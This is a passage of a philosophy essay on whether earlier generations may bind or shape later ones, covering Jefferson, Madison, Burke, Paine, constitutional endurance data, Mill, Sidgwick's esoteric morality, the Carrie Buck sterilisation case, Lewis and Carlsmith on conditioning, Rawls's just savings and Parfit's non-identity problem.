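Madison thought Jefferson's doctrine might fit constitutions in theory, but saw powerful objections to it in practice. A government rebuilt so often would never gain the "prejudices in its favor" that come with age. Each rebuilding would breed factions and might leave the country with no government between constitutions. Letting ordinary laws expire would endanger property, since most property rights depend on them. As the expiry date approached, land would lose value, steady work would seem less worthwhile, and the shrewdest people would take advantage of everyone else.

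These worries are reasonable, but the one about prejudice supports less than Madison wanted, because a habit of reverence protects bad constitutions just as well as good ones.

Madison disagreed with Jefferson in principle about irrevocable laws, which include public debts. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The dead drained the fields and built the harbours, and people who benefit from that work owe something for it. Some debts are also taken on for people not yet born, as when a country borrows to fight off a conqueror whose rule would have burdened its descendants for generations. Madison thought the existing American debt was perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit. He sensibly held that the living should not have to pay more than the dead had advanced to them. By that test he and Jefferson agree about a king who borrows to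 eat and drink, because such a king advances his successors nothing.

But Madison also says that the living can settle this debt only by carrying out the will of the dead, which doesn't follow. A settler who inherits a flood wall may well owe its upkeep and the remaining payments on the loan. If the builder also wanted the land behind the wall to stay common for ever, that wish is not part of the wall's cost, and the settler can pay for the wall without obeying it. Any calculation of what she owes should also include the damage the builders did, since they may have cut down the forest that used to hold the river back.

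### Does silence count as consent?

Even a fair account of debts does not explain why a person must obey a law she never agreed to. Madison argued that she consents tacitly, and he inferred this consent "where no positive dissent appears". He thought a majority's right to command a minority comes from an agreement, not from nature, and that the first such agreement had to be unanimous. People born later took no part in it. Unless they consent tacitly, either every newcomer must expressly accept majority rule or everyone must unanimously re-enact every law each time someone comes of age. Madison thought no society could do either, so rejecting tacit consent would mean giving up civil society.

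This objection does apply to Jefferson. Even if laws expire every 19 years, as he proposed, a majority can still bind a minority, and the laws bind everyone who comes of age before they expire. He needs a reason why these people must obey, and he cannot say that they all agreed.

But Madison has shown only that something must justify majority rule, not that silence does. Hume believed that people owe allegiance, whether or not they consent, because society could not survive without it. His objection to Locke also counts against Madison. A man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Committee members who stay quiet when the chair asks for objections have agreed, because they could have stopped the plan by speaking. But Madison did not think that a farmer could escape a tax by announcing that he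 dissented. Nor was the silence of the roughly 700,000 people enslaved in the United States in 1790 a sign that they agreed to the Constitution.

Madison might reply that he meant the public's dissent, and that a people who wanted to be rid of a law would get rid of it. His argument would then depend on how easily they could do so, and Jefferson doubted that it was easy. Madison partly admits this problem when he calls the operation of tacit consent "dangerous" and hopes that wise plans of government will remedy it. On this reading, the silence of the living counts in favour of an inherited law to the extent that they have an easy and effective way to change it.

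### Burke's partnership and Paine's reply

Edmund Burke, a member of the British parliament, gave the dead a much larger role. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he described society as a partnership in science, art and virtue. He argued that its purposes take many generations to achieve, so the partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living.

He was right that some good things take longer than a lifetime. No single generation could have produced the common law or modern astronomy, and one that threw out its inheritance every 19 years would rob its successors as well as its ancestors. Jefferson's own principle supports this, because someone who holds land in usufruct may not ruin it. Madison liked this implication and wished Congress would announce the principle to restrain the living from imposing unjust burdens on later generations.

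However, Burke's partnership is a bad model for settling who should decide. Business partners can negotiate or leave, but the dead and the unborn can do neither, so someone living has to speak for them. In 1790, kings, nobles and bishops were eager to do so. Such self-appointed agents may preserve things the unborn will not want.

Burke had relied on the English parliament of 1688, which submitted itself and its posterity to the new monarchs for ever. Paine answered in 1791 that no parliament ever had that power, and he called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. One generation, he said, has no more property in the next than one man has in another. But he did not want laws to lapse. *Thomas Paine Versus Edmund Burke, Part 4* quotes him as saying that an old law continues because the living have not repealed it, and that "the non-repealing passes for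 consent". He therefore agreed with Jefferson that one generation cannot bind the next, and with Madison that the living can consent to old laws by leaving them in place. His argument is decisive against laws that are declared unrepealable, but it offers little against laws that are merely very hard to repeal.

### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions have not long outlived the generation that adopted them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 national constitutions between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. It was about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they report that only half last more than nineteen years, the limit Jefferson proposed.

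He would have taken little comfort from the coincidence, because about half of the replacements came within three years of a change of regime, and wars and coups caused many of them. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 and stayed authoritarian under nearly all of them. As Conner says, the long survival of the United States Constitution fulfilled Madison's wish, but that is a single and very unusual case, and the Constitution lasted partly because judges kept reinterpreting it.

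Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. They estimated ease of amendment from each constitution's procedures, allowing for other causes of reform. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Countries did not adopt their amendment rules at random, so some of this gap may reflect calmer politics in the countries with easier rules. But easier amendment could plausibly help a constitution last, because people who cannot change a rule legally have a reason to discard the whole document. Replacement also changes more of the text than amendment does. Across 92 features, constitutions correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions after a year with amendments, while replacements correlated at only 0.53 with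 their predecessors. Burke had similarly argued that a state without the means of some change cannot preserve itself.

Rigid constitutions fail early because they are only written documents, which generals and crowds can ignore. This gives the settlement's founders a selfish reason to let later settlers amend the charter. It would not persuade founders who could build the water system, because a mechanism that enforced itself would take away the remedy people have relied on, which is ignoring the rules.

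### Asking the living at intervals

Some American states use a method that falls between repeal and expiry. Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (2026)* lists 14 states whose rules require asking voters every 10, 16 or 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the constitution, though Oklahoma's officials have not put the question on the ballot since 1970. The old constitution stays in force meanwhile, which avoids the gap Madison warned of, and nobody has to campaign to get the question asked.

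Voters nearly always decline to call a convention. All 22 of these questions between 2000 and 2022 failed, and according to MSUToday's *Ask the expert* (2026), the last to pass was in Rhode Island in 1984. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports another defeat on 3 November 2026, with about three-quarters voting no in an early count. Support was highest among the young, but a poll in CBS News' *Michigan voters oppose constitutional convention by nearly 2 to 1* put it at only 45% even among voters under 30.

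These votes are better evidence of consent than the silence Madison relied on, because voters were asked, but they don't show clear approval. Quinn Yeargain, the law professor whom MSUToday interviewed, notes that only a bare majority of people in surveys know that their state has a constitution, and that voters may be afraid to let politicians rewrite all of it. Michigan's voters can also propose single amendments themselves, so they have less need of a convention. The default also matters. In Maryland in 2010, 48% voted yes and 40% voted no, but the proposal failed because it needed a majority of everyone who took part in the election. Leaving the question blank was in effect a vote to keep the constitution an earlier generation had written.

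### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people. It also protects the division of the country into states and the states' part in making federal law. The drafters remembered March 1933, when an intimidated parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority that the old constitution required for amendments, to let Hitler's government make laws on its own.

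A follower of Jefferson can accept much of this. A majority that abolishes elections decides for everyone who would have voted in later ones, so a ban on this limits one generation's power over the next, as does the rule that stops the first settlers from selling their only river. Paine's principle supports the ban too, since people who do not own their successors cannot hand them over to a dictator.

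That defence covers only rules that keep other choices open, but drafters have also protected rules that don't. Article V of the United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery within the states, but too few states ratified it. Both provisions were meant to protect one group's domination of another. Germany's unamendable federal structure is a milder case, but it's hard to see why a later majority that preferred a unitary democracy should be unable to have one. An unamendable clause also gives judges the final say on its meaning, because no ordinary amendment can override their interpretation.

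Such a clause also cannot enforce itself. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 prohibited amendments for ten years, but the country had a new constitution by 1831. Article 79(3) will not stop a party that is ready to arrest its opponents, but it is more useful against leaders who want to dismantle a democracy gradually and legally. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt another constitution, though German lawyers disagree about whether even that could remove the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

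## 1859 to 1943: ruling people for their own good and shaping those to come

Jefferson and Paine denied that the dead may rule the living. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even a majority of the living may use power against an adult's will only to prevent harm to other people. If a man is drinking himself to death, his neighbours may reason and plead with him and tell him what they think of him, but his own good does not entitle them to stop him. Locke had said something similar about the care of souls. Mill extended it to the whole of life. He also applied it to public opinion as well as the law, because he thought a disapproving society can control people more thoroughly than a magistrate can.

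### Mill's reasons

Mill judged moral questions by their effect on human interests, which he understood broadly to include people's interest in developing their own minds and characters. Because he did not rely on a natural right to be left alone, he had to show that compelling people for their own good usually turns out badly.

Part of Mill's case is that rulers make mistakes. People who silence an opinion assume that they cannot be wrong about it, yet what they feel sure of depends largely on where they grew up. He wrote that the causes that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. He expected the reply that governments also levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, and that nobody wants them to stop acting. He answered that we may rely on an opinion when everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has managed to. A ruler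 who forbids the attempt loses that reason for confidence. The settlement's founders would lose it too if they built their water system, because later settlers could no longer try an alternative to find out whether common ownership was a mistake.

Mill also argued that people know and care more about their own lives than officials do. Officials must rely on general assumptions about people they have never met. This argument is convincing for marriage or a career, but much less so for medicines, because a pharmacist usually knows more about them than the customer. Mill made some allowance for ignorance. He would let the law require warning labels on poisons, since no buyer can want to be unaware that a product is poisonous. He would also let an official pull a man back from a bridge the official knows to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into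 the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official may warn him but not hold him back, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. The rescue is justified by something the man already wants, as with the unconscious patient who needs blood.

Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public will probably interfere wrongly, because people mistake their own disgust for a reason. He imagined a country with a Muslim majority that bans pork for everyone. Pork revolts the majority, and they sincerely believe that God forbids it. A Christian who objects can only say that the public has no business with what a person eats, and must then accept the same objection when Christians are the majority and want to close the theatres. This is Locke's argument from symmetry, without the assumption that there is one true religion.

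Critics have long objected that hardly anything a person does affects only himself. A drinker, for example, may have children to feed. Mill accepted this, and said that others may step in when someone breaks a definite duty to another person. He thought a police officer should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. He also thought society could put up with vaguer harms, such as a bad example, for the sake of freedom. This line is workable, though people who disagree about our duties to one another will draw it in different places.

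### Children and "barbarians"

Mill limited his rule to people whose faculties are mature. He allowed adults to protect children against their own actions, and he relied on this exception when he defended the freedom of adults. He said that society has people's whole childhood to make them capable of rational conduct, and that each generation is "master both of the training and the entire circumstances" of the next. If many people still grow up unable to manage their lives, he argued, society has itself to blame and should not ask for more power.

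That is a good argument against meddling magistrates, but it leaves schools with a power that Mill denied the police. He saw some of the danger. He wanted public examinations to check that children were learning, but on religion and politics he wanted examiners to ask only what people believe and on what grounds. He thought it evil for the state to try to bias its citizens' conclusions on disputed subjects. This protects children more from the government than from their parents, since Mill expected them to grow up as Anglicans or dissenters like their parents, only better informed.

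In the same passage Mill made an exception for whole peoples. He wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians," provided that the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds. Until a people can improve through free and equal discussion, he argued, the best it can hope for is to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne.

Tunick (2006) notes in *Tolerant Imperialism* that Mill spent roughly half his life working for the East India Company, the trading company that had come to govern much of India. Lal remarks in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos* that Mill nearly hides the connection in his autobiography.

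Mill meant the despotism to end, and Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), piece together the stages from his later writings. The ruler first teaches obedience and steady work, and Mill thought even slavery might be justified at this stage. The ruler then replaces personal commands with general laws, which leave people to manage more for themselves. Mill's one example of this stage was a form of socialism like that of the Jesuits in Paraguay. Chiu and Taylor think a better example from his writings is the peasant who pays a fixed rent and keeps the rest of his crop, and so has a reason to plan and save. Later the ruler encourages his subjects to resist local tyrants and think about the interests of the whole country, and he calls their representatives together to advise him, by which time they can govern without him.

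It is much less clear why he would let them. Mill hinted that a king may give his subjects power to defeat the nobles. For colonies he relied on expert officials like his own colleagues, who he thought had no interests to consider except those of the governed. Chiu and Taylor object that he never explains why foreign officials would care more about Indians' interests than Indian rulers would. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill himself called it a commonplace that men in general are unfit for power. He also described how the British in Bengal mistook hereditary rent collectors for landowners and gave them the land, which the collectors did nothing to improve. Earlier, according to Tunick, the Company's rice monopolies had contributed to the famine of 1770, which killed a third of Bengal's population.

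Mill was more careful about people closer to home. He detested Mormon polygamy, but when a writer proposed an expedition to civilise the Mormons by force, he denied that any community has a right to do this to another. Opponents could send missionaries. He added that the Mormons were attacking nobody, that they should let anyone leave who wished to, and that the women affected had not asked outsiders for help. Chiu and Taylor say this is consistent with his view of India, because he thought argument could reach the Mormons. It is consistent, but his view of India then depends on the false belief that argument could not reach Indians. Indian philosophers had been disputing for more than two thousand years. Akbar, an emperor in India and Mill's own example of a good despot, held debates among Muslims, Hindus, Jains and Christians in the 1570s.

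Tunick defends Mill as a "tolerant imperialist". He argues that Mill used "civilising" to mean giving a people the rule of law and the habit of cooperation, not turning them into Englishmen. Mill also tolerated Indian practices that he thought illiberal. This answers critics who say he wanted everyone to live like the English, but it doesn't answer the objection that the ruler alone decides who is unready and when they have become ready.

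Mill compared such peoples to children, but childhood has safeguards that colonial rule lacked. The law fixes the age at which childhood ends, parents cannot extend it even if they think their child is immature, and everyone who votes on the age was once a child. No member of the British parliament had been such a colonial subject or expected to become one. The subjects also could not easily prove that they were ready, because a ruler can take protest as a sign of unruliness and silence as a sign of apathy. Every empire will consider itself civilised, just as every ruler in Locke's reply to Proast considered his own religion the true one. Mill required that the despotism really improve people, but no one can confirm this beforehand, and afterwards the rulers tend to write the assessment. In 1858 Mill drafted the East India Company's own account of the improvements it had made in India. A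 fixed end date, or a judge whom the rulers did not appoint, would have met part of the objection, but his scheme included neither.

### Sidgwick and the publicity test

Mill at least published his case for despotism, so Indians who read English could dispute it. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher of the next generation, considered actions that do good only if most people don't know about them.

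Like Mill, Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who held that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he pointed out that teaching a moral rule is also an act, to be judged by its results. Suppose the settlement forbids anyone to touch the reserve grain. The keeper notices that one sack will rot before the winter and quietly gives it to a hungry family. If nobody hears of the gift, it does only good. If people hear of it, others will make exceptions with less care, and the reserve may be gone by spring. On Sidgwick's view, the keeper may be right to give the sack away and yet wrong to recommend such gifts in public. He also saw that announcing this conclusion could do the same damage, so the few who can be trusted with it should mostly keep it to themselves.

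Sidgwick was an unlikely defender of secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* recounts that he gave up his college fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the articles of the Church of England. He also published his argument for secrecy, even though it implied that the argument itself should be kept secret. The philosopher Bernard Williams later called the view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The name fits because Sidgwick divided society into enlightened utilitarians and everyone else, much as Mill divided officials from the people they were improving.

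In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick. They argue that if results decide what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend. Cholbi's *What's wrong with esoteric morality* (2021) describes how defenders of this view answer objections. Some critics say that a morality people must not know about isn't a morality at all. Defenders reply that this settles by definition the moral question of whether to tell people. Other critics think it unfair to hold people to a standard that others hide from them. Defenders reply that nobody need blame a person for keeping the ordinary rules. They also admit that secrecy involves deception, but say that deception is usually, not always, wrong.

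Brad Hooker, whose own theory they had attacked, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) by defending the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying their conduct to one another. He traced this idea through Rawls to Kant. Cholbi offers another reason for the requirement. Under a moral theory, some people must carry burdens for others, and whether a burden is justified depends partly on what it is like for the person carrying it, who is best placed to know. In the granary case, another family may have needed the sack more, and the keeper cannot find out what that family would say without telling them what he is doing.

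De Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that a claim can be true and still do harm when people hear it. But even if that saves their theory, it doesn't give anyone the right to govern by it. Secrecy also damages trust in a way that is easy to underestimate. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Singer has softened his moral demands in public because of his views on secrecy. Whether or not Caplan is right, anyone who defends secret moralities in print gives people reason to wonder whether he is telling them what he believes or what he thinks is good for them to hear. A government under the same suspicion would have trouble persuading people even when it was telling the truth.

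The dispute suggests that rulers should be able to explain a policy to the people it governs, including their real reasons for it, and still carry it out. They may keep some secrets. The police cannot announce which house they will search tomorrow, but they can explain why they keep such plans secret and let a court review them. The granary keeper could propose a public rule that lets him give away grain that is about to rot, but if he gives it away secretly because he knows the settlers would vote against the rule, he is overruling them.

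The test is better at exposing bad policies than at confirming good ones. Kant, who proposed a version of it in 1795, noticed that a ruler with overwhelming power need not hide anything. Mill explained in print why Indians should have no vote, and British rule continued. So a policy does not pass just because officials announced it and nothing happened. The people who heard the explanation also need some way to answer it, and future generations have none. The founders can still leave them an honest record that includes unflattering reasons.

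### The sterilisation of Carrie Buck

By the 1920s, several governments were deciding which of their citizens should have children. They drew on eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling reproduction, which the English scientist Francis Galton had named in 1883. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates whom officials judged to have a hereditary mental defect. Officials first chose Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had sent her to an institution near Lynchburg after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her lawyer, who had once sat on the institution's board, called no witnesses in her defence. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of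 imbeciles are enough". He meant Buck, her mother and her baby, who later made the honour roll at her school.

Virginia sterilised more than 8,000 other people before it repealed the main parts of the law in 1974, according to a state historical marker in Charlottesville. Sweden's official statistics show almost 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, though many of the later patients had asked for the operation. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a 1933 law.

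Mill's rule would not clearly have prevented this, because the eugenicists also said they were preventing harm to others. Mill had written that it is a crime against a child to bring it into the world without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life. He thought the state could legitimately forbid couples to marry if they could not support a family. His warnings about fallibility are more useful here. Virginia's officials were sure of a theory of heredity that was wrong about Buck, and the operation left her no way to benefit when people discovered the mistake.

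The programme also did badly on publicity, even though the law was public. In 1928 doctors sterilised Buck's younger sister, Doris, and told her they had operated on her appendix. She and her husband tried for years to have children, and she learned the truth about half a century later.

### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, published *The Abolition of Man* in 1943, when eugenics still had respectable supporters. He was more concerned with what would follow if science learned to shape character than with sterilisation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes the book at length in a 2024 essay, reports an argument that goes roughly like this.

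1. When people gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others, because whoever controls the new technique can use it on everyone else.
2. Earlier generations also gain power over later ones, because they shape the world and the minds that their successors start with.
3. If one age learns, "by eugenics and scientific education", to make its descendants whatever it pleases, everyone born afterwards will be subject to its choices. They may have marvellous machines, but that age will have decided how they use them.
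4. Only a small part of that age will hold the power, so a few hundred people will rule billions. Lewis calls them the conditioners.
5. The conditioners will regard conscience as one more thing they can manufacture, so they cannot consult it about what to make. Only their own impulses will be left to guide them.

This is an early description of what later writers call lock-in. Some steps in the argument are loose. Carlsmith points out that selling someone a plane ticket doesn't give you power over him in the way that bombing him does, and that a new technique can leave everybody with more power than before. But the claim about generations doesn't depend on those steps, because a generation that could fix its descendants' values would have a power over them that they could never have over it.

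Lewis did not object to adults shaping the young, which he knew they had always done. In the older kind of education, teachers passed on a standard that they had received and were themselves bound to obey. He called this standard the Tao, a Chinese word he used for the moral law he believed all the great traditions had recognised. He compared such teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, and conditioners to poultry-keepers, who make birds this way or that for purposes the birds know nothing about. He gave the example of a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country. A father who believes this is initiating his son into something he thinks is true, while a father who doesn't, but finds it useful for young men to believe it, is conditioning him.

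Lewis thought that only moral realism could support this contrast. In his view, ruling without tyranny requires "a dogmatic belief in objective value", because an objective standard binds both ruler and ruled, and without it the ruler has only his own wishes. But a sincere father can still send his son to die in a stupid war. Sepúlveda believed in an objective moral law, and Holmes seems to have been entirely sincere about Carrie Buck, yet neither was right.

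Part of the contrast does not depend on moral realism. A father who teaches a rule that he accepts gives his son a standard to judge him by, since a boy who has learned to value honesty can call his father a liar. The poultry-keeper gives his birds no such standard. His method also fails the publicity test, because a father who used it could not very well tell his son, "I don't believe this, but it suits me that you should." Sidgwick's enlightened few would be in the same position whenever they taught the public to follow rules that they privately thought mistaken.

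### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, complains that Lewis hardly considers what people should do if there is no Tao. The claim that everyone is a tyrant unless realism is true gives us a reason to hope for realism, but no evidence for it. Carlsmith also thinks the charge of tyranny is too broad, even if realism is false.

Carlsmith asks us to imagine a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. Diverting it is different from rewiring Alice's brain, because Alice never exists and Bob never had other values for you to override. Carlsmith adds that most of our influence on distant generations works this way, because it changes which people will exist (the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek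 Parfit made famous).

The distinction is real, but it covers only some of what worried Lewis. His book begins by discussing a school textbook, which influences children who already exist. Carlsmith admits that choosing who will exist can be tyrannical too, as when a dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None of the copies could complain that the dictator had altered him, so the objection must be that the dictator took for himself the sole right to decide what everyone would be like.

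Lewis had also said that the last generations would be slaves because someone else had chosen their will. In Carlsmith's reply, you create Bob because you know that he will choose joy when he is given a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. Bob can think about it for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. If you learned tomorrow that a powerful being had created you to have your present values, you would be just as free to leave your job as you were yesterday. Everyone's character has causes, and it is hard to see why a cause takes away freedom only when somebody intended it.

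I think this refutes the claim that Bob is a slave, but it does not show that you had a right to choose his character. His gratitude is poor evidence of that right, since you picked him partly for his love of life. It also matters that Bob can reconsider. Suppose you had made him unable to doubt the value of joy, or uneasy whenever he heard an argument against it. He might still choose without threats, but he would have lost the usual way people discover that their upbringing misled them.

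Carlsmith's remaining reply is that, if anti-realism is true, parents fail Lewis's standard too. Suppose a mother is deciding whether to teach her small son to share. She can't ask what he would want on reflection, because he doesn't yet have settled values to reflect with. Whatever she teaches will come from her own values, so by Lewis's standard she is a poultry-keeper too. Leaving his character to chance would be no more legitimate. A standard that every parent fails can't show what is wrong with the conditioners in particular.

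This refutes the standard as Lewis states it, but we still have good reasons to fear conditioners more than mothers. The boy will meet teachers, friends and relatives who do not all agree with his mother. Millions of parents teach different values, so the next generation can compare the results. If a single office set everyone's values, nobody would have a different upbringing that could help them point out its errors.

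### Argument and conditioning

Carlsmith largely agrees with Lewis that anti-realism offers no obvious way to distinguish some moral arguments from propaganda. For a realist, two people who argue about morality can be looking for the same truth, like two people checking a sum. An anti-realist can describe some arguments in a similar way, when one person helps the other see what her own values imply. But if they disagree about what ultimately matters, it seems that one can only cause the other's mind to change. This difficulty affects the very idea of offering people values instead of imposing them, since an offer is supposed to work through the other person's own judgment.

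His partial answer is that we can still tell methods apart by whether people agreed to the exchange, understood what it might do to them and could leave. How someone's values are changed matters too. Carlsmith is happy for someone to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He adds that realism wouldn't make the adjustment acceptable, any more than Christianity obliges Christians to support an inquisition. Las Casas, who was as sure of the truth as anyone, had reached much the same conclusion. These tests would have been enough to condemn what the doctors did to Doris Buck, though they don't explain what makes an argument rational.

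Carlsmith does allow some forced changes of mind. In his example, a Nazi is about to shoot five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, since most people would let you kill the man. But he thinks you may not fire it at a harmless neighbour who stacks paperclips in her garden, however odd her values seem. This is close to Mill's rule, applied to minds as well as actions, and rulers could stretch it in the same way. Holmes also spoke of preventing crimes, but he meant crimes by children who had not been conceived. The dart is defensible because the gunman already exists, the threat is immediate and nothing milder will work.

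Carlsmith wrote his essay for a series about artificial intelligence, and he warns developers not to take too much comfort from the case of Bob. They train a system by adjusting it repeatedly, perhaps after it has acquired aims of its own. If such systems matter morally, this may be closer to rewiring Alice than to creating Bob.

### Who would hold the technology

Lewis assumed that the conditioners would be people who had thrown off conventional morality. Regina Rini, a philosopher writing in 2015, expected that better-designed defaults and, eventually, gene editing would let more ordinary people influence the morals of later generations. No gene codes for a moral belief, but an edit might affect how readily people trust others or how strongly they prefer their own ethnic group.

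Rini takes the case for doing this seriously. If we can make future people more caring and less racist, it seems that we should, especially as they will have to finish work we have only begun. But she doubts that we should be so confident in most of our moral views, and she thinks future people might resent our influence on their moral judgment. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom she cites, had made a fuller case against such interference. She also suspects that the technology would belong to those who already benefit from how society is arranged. They might then produce generations less willing to question harmful or oppressive norms.

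This could happen without anyone behaving like Lewis's conditioners. Most people would agree that trust is good, and a government could promote it with a clear conscience. A trusting population would also be easier to rule, and the government might not notice how much that had influenced its choice. Virginia's officials also thought they were serving the public, and the people they sterilised were mostly poor and had little chance of being heard.

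A reader replied to Rini that later engineers can undo whatever genetic engineers do. That may be true of the genes, but somebody would have to want to undo the change. If it had made people more trusting, they would be less likely to suspect that anything was wrong.

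## 1971 to 2001: whether people not yet born can consent

People who do not exist yet cannot agree to anything. If a government shapes their minds thoroughly enough, their later approval is poor evidence in its favour. Another approach is to work out what everyone would agree to if they could bargain on fair terms. John Rawls tried this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which revived the social contract as a thought experiment.

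### Choosing without knowing one's generation

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their class, sex, talents or religion. Someone who may turn out to be poor has a reason to look after the poor. They also do not know which generation they belong to, so they cannot favour their own. They have to agree on how much each generation should save for the next, and Rawls counts farms, machines, knowledge and just institutions as savings, as well as money.

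The veil protects later generations less than one might expect. Rawls assumed that all the parties belong to the same generation, though they do not know which. Earlier generations have already saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Parties who care only about themselves therefore do best by saving nothing.

His rule of judging a society by its worst-off members makes this worse. Suppose each generation in the settlement produces 100 units of goods, and saving 10 of them gives the next generation 15 more. If every generation saves, the first lives on 90 and all the others on 105. If none saves, they all live on 100. Saving helps everyone except the first generation, but someone who looks only at the worst position will reject it, because 90 is less than 100.

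Rawls saw both problems. In 1971 he did not apply the rule about the worst-off to saving, and he assumed that the parties care about their descendants, as heads of families do. The parties then save, but only because he has given them some of the concern for later people that the argument was supposed to justify. The assumption also doesn't protect distant generations, because a man who cares about his children and grandchildren may still bury waste that will leak in 300 years.

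Rawls's later work has a better rule, which *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024) describes as the savings principle that any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow. A generation that wishes its ancestors had saved must save too. Critics object that this ignores the first generation, which saves but inherits nothing. The paper defends Rawls against this objection. One possible defence is that the parties do not know whether they are first. In a settlement that lasts twenty generations, each party has a 19 in 20 chance of gaining 5 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 10. Most people would think that fair, although Rawls did not want the parties to gamble on such odds.

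Nobody actually makes the agreement in Rawls's thought experiment. *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009) says that the lack of mutuality between generations rules out a real contract, but that theorists can rebuild the thought experiment to model that mutuality. Used this way, the veil of ignorance is a good test of fairness. The founders should ask whether they would still like their charter if they might be born under it in its three-hundredth year. If so, they have a reason to think it is fair, but they still don't have the settlers' permission.

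The veil works much less well when the choice also affects how many generations there will be. Suppose the founders can farm carefully, so that twenty generations live on about 105 units each, or exhaust the soil, so that two generations live on 200 and the settlement then dies out. If the parties assume they will exist, they should exhaust the soil, since everyone who ever lives there will be nearly twice as rich. Derek Parfit compared this assumption to choosing a principle that disadvantages women while knowing that you are a man. But if the parties treat never existing as a risk, they will favour whatever produces the most people, even if those people live badly. Parfit thought this made no sense either, because although we can imagine a history without us, we do exist and so can't suppose that we may turn out never to have existed.

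Rawls himself had dismissed the idea of a meeting of everyone who might ever live as too fantastic. His veil of ignorance can help the founders divide goods among generations that will exist anyway, but not decide which generations should exist.

### Parfit's non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that a problem arises even when the number of people stays the same. Many decisions are different-people choices, which change who will exist as well as how they will live. Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, illustrates this with a society that can either deplete its resources or save them. Depletion does not affect living standards for 300 years, but in 400 years everyone will have a life barely worth living. If the society saves, the people alive in 400 years will have good lives.

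Suppose that 10 million people will be alive in 400 years under either policy. Lives at that time score 10 each under depletion and 80 each under saving, and a life that scores below 0 is not worth living.

1. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived at another time, they would almost certainly have had a different child.
2. A policy on resources affects where people work, how they travel and whom they meet. After 400 years, nobody alive under depletion is someone who would have existed under saving.
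3. So a woman who scores 10 under depletion could never have scored 80. Her only alternative was not to exist.
4. Her life is worth living, so depletion is not worse for her than the alternative. The same is true of everyone else alive at the time.
5. If an act can be wrong only because it makes someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, depletion does no wrong to anyone alive in 400 years.

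Yet depletion seems plainly wrong.

The second step is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. If a grant for a term abroad can change who is born within one generation, an energy policy can surely change who makes up a whole population over four centuries.

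The problem also arises within one family. In *Wrongful Life*, McMahan (2001) imagines a couple who suspect that one of them carries a genetic defect that would cause moderately severe cognitive impairment in a child. They ask a physician to screen them before they conceive, and he carelessly assures them that there is no risk. If a correct result would have led them to conceive later, or with a different sperm, they would have had a different child. A careful physician would therefore not have given the impaired child a better life, and the careless one has made nobody worse off. A physician who made the same mistake during a pregnancy, when treatment could still have cured the fetus, would be equally careless but would have made the child worse off.

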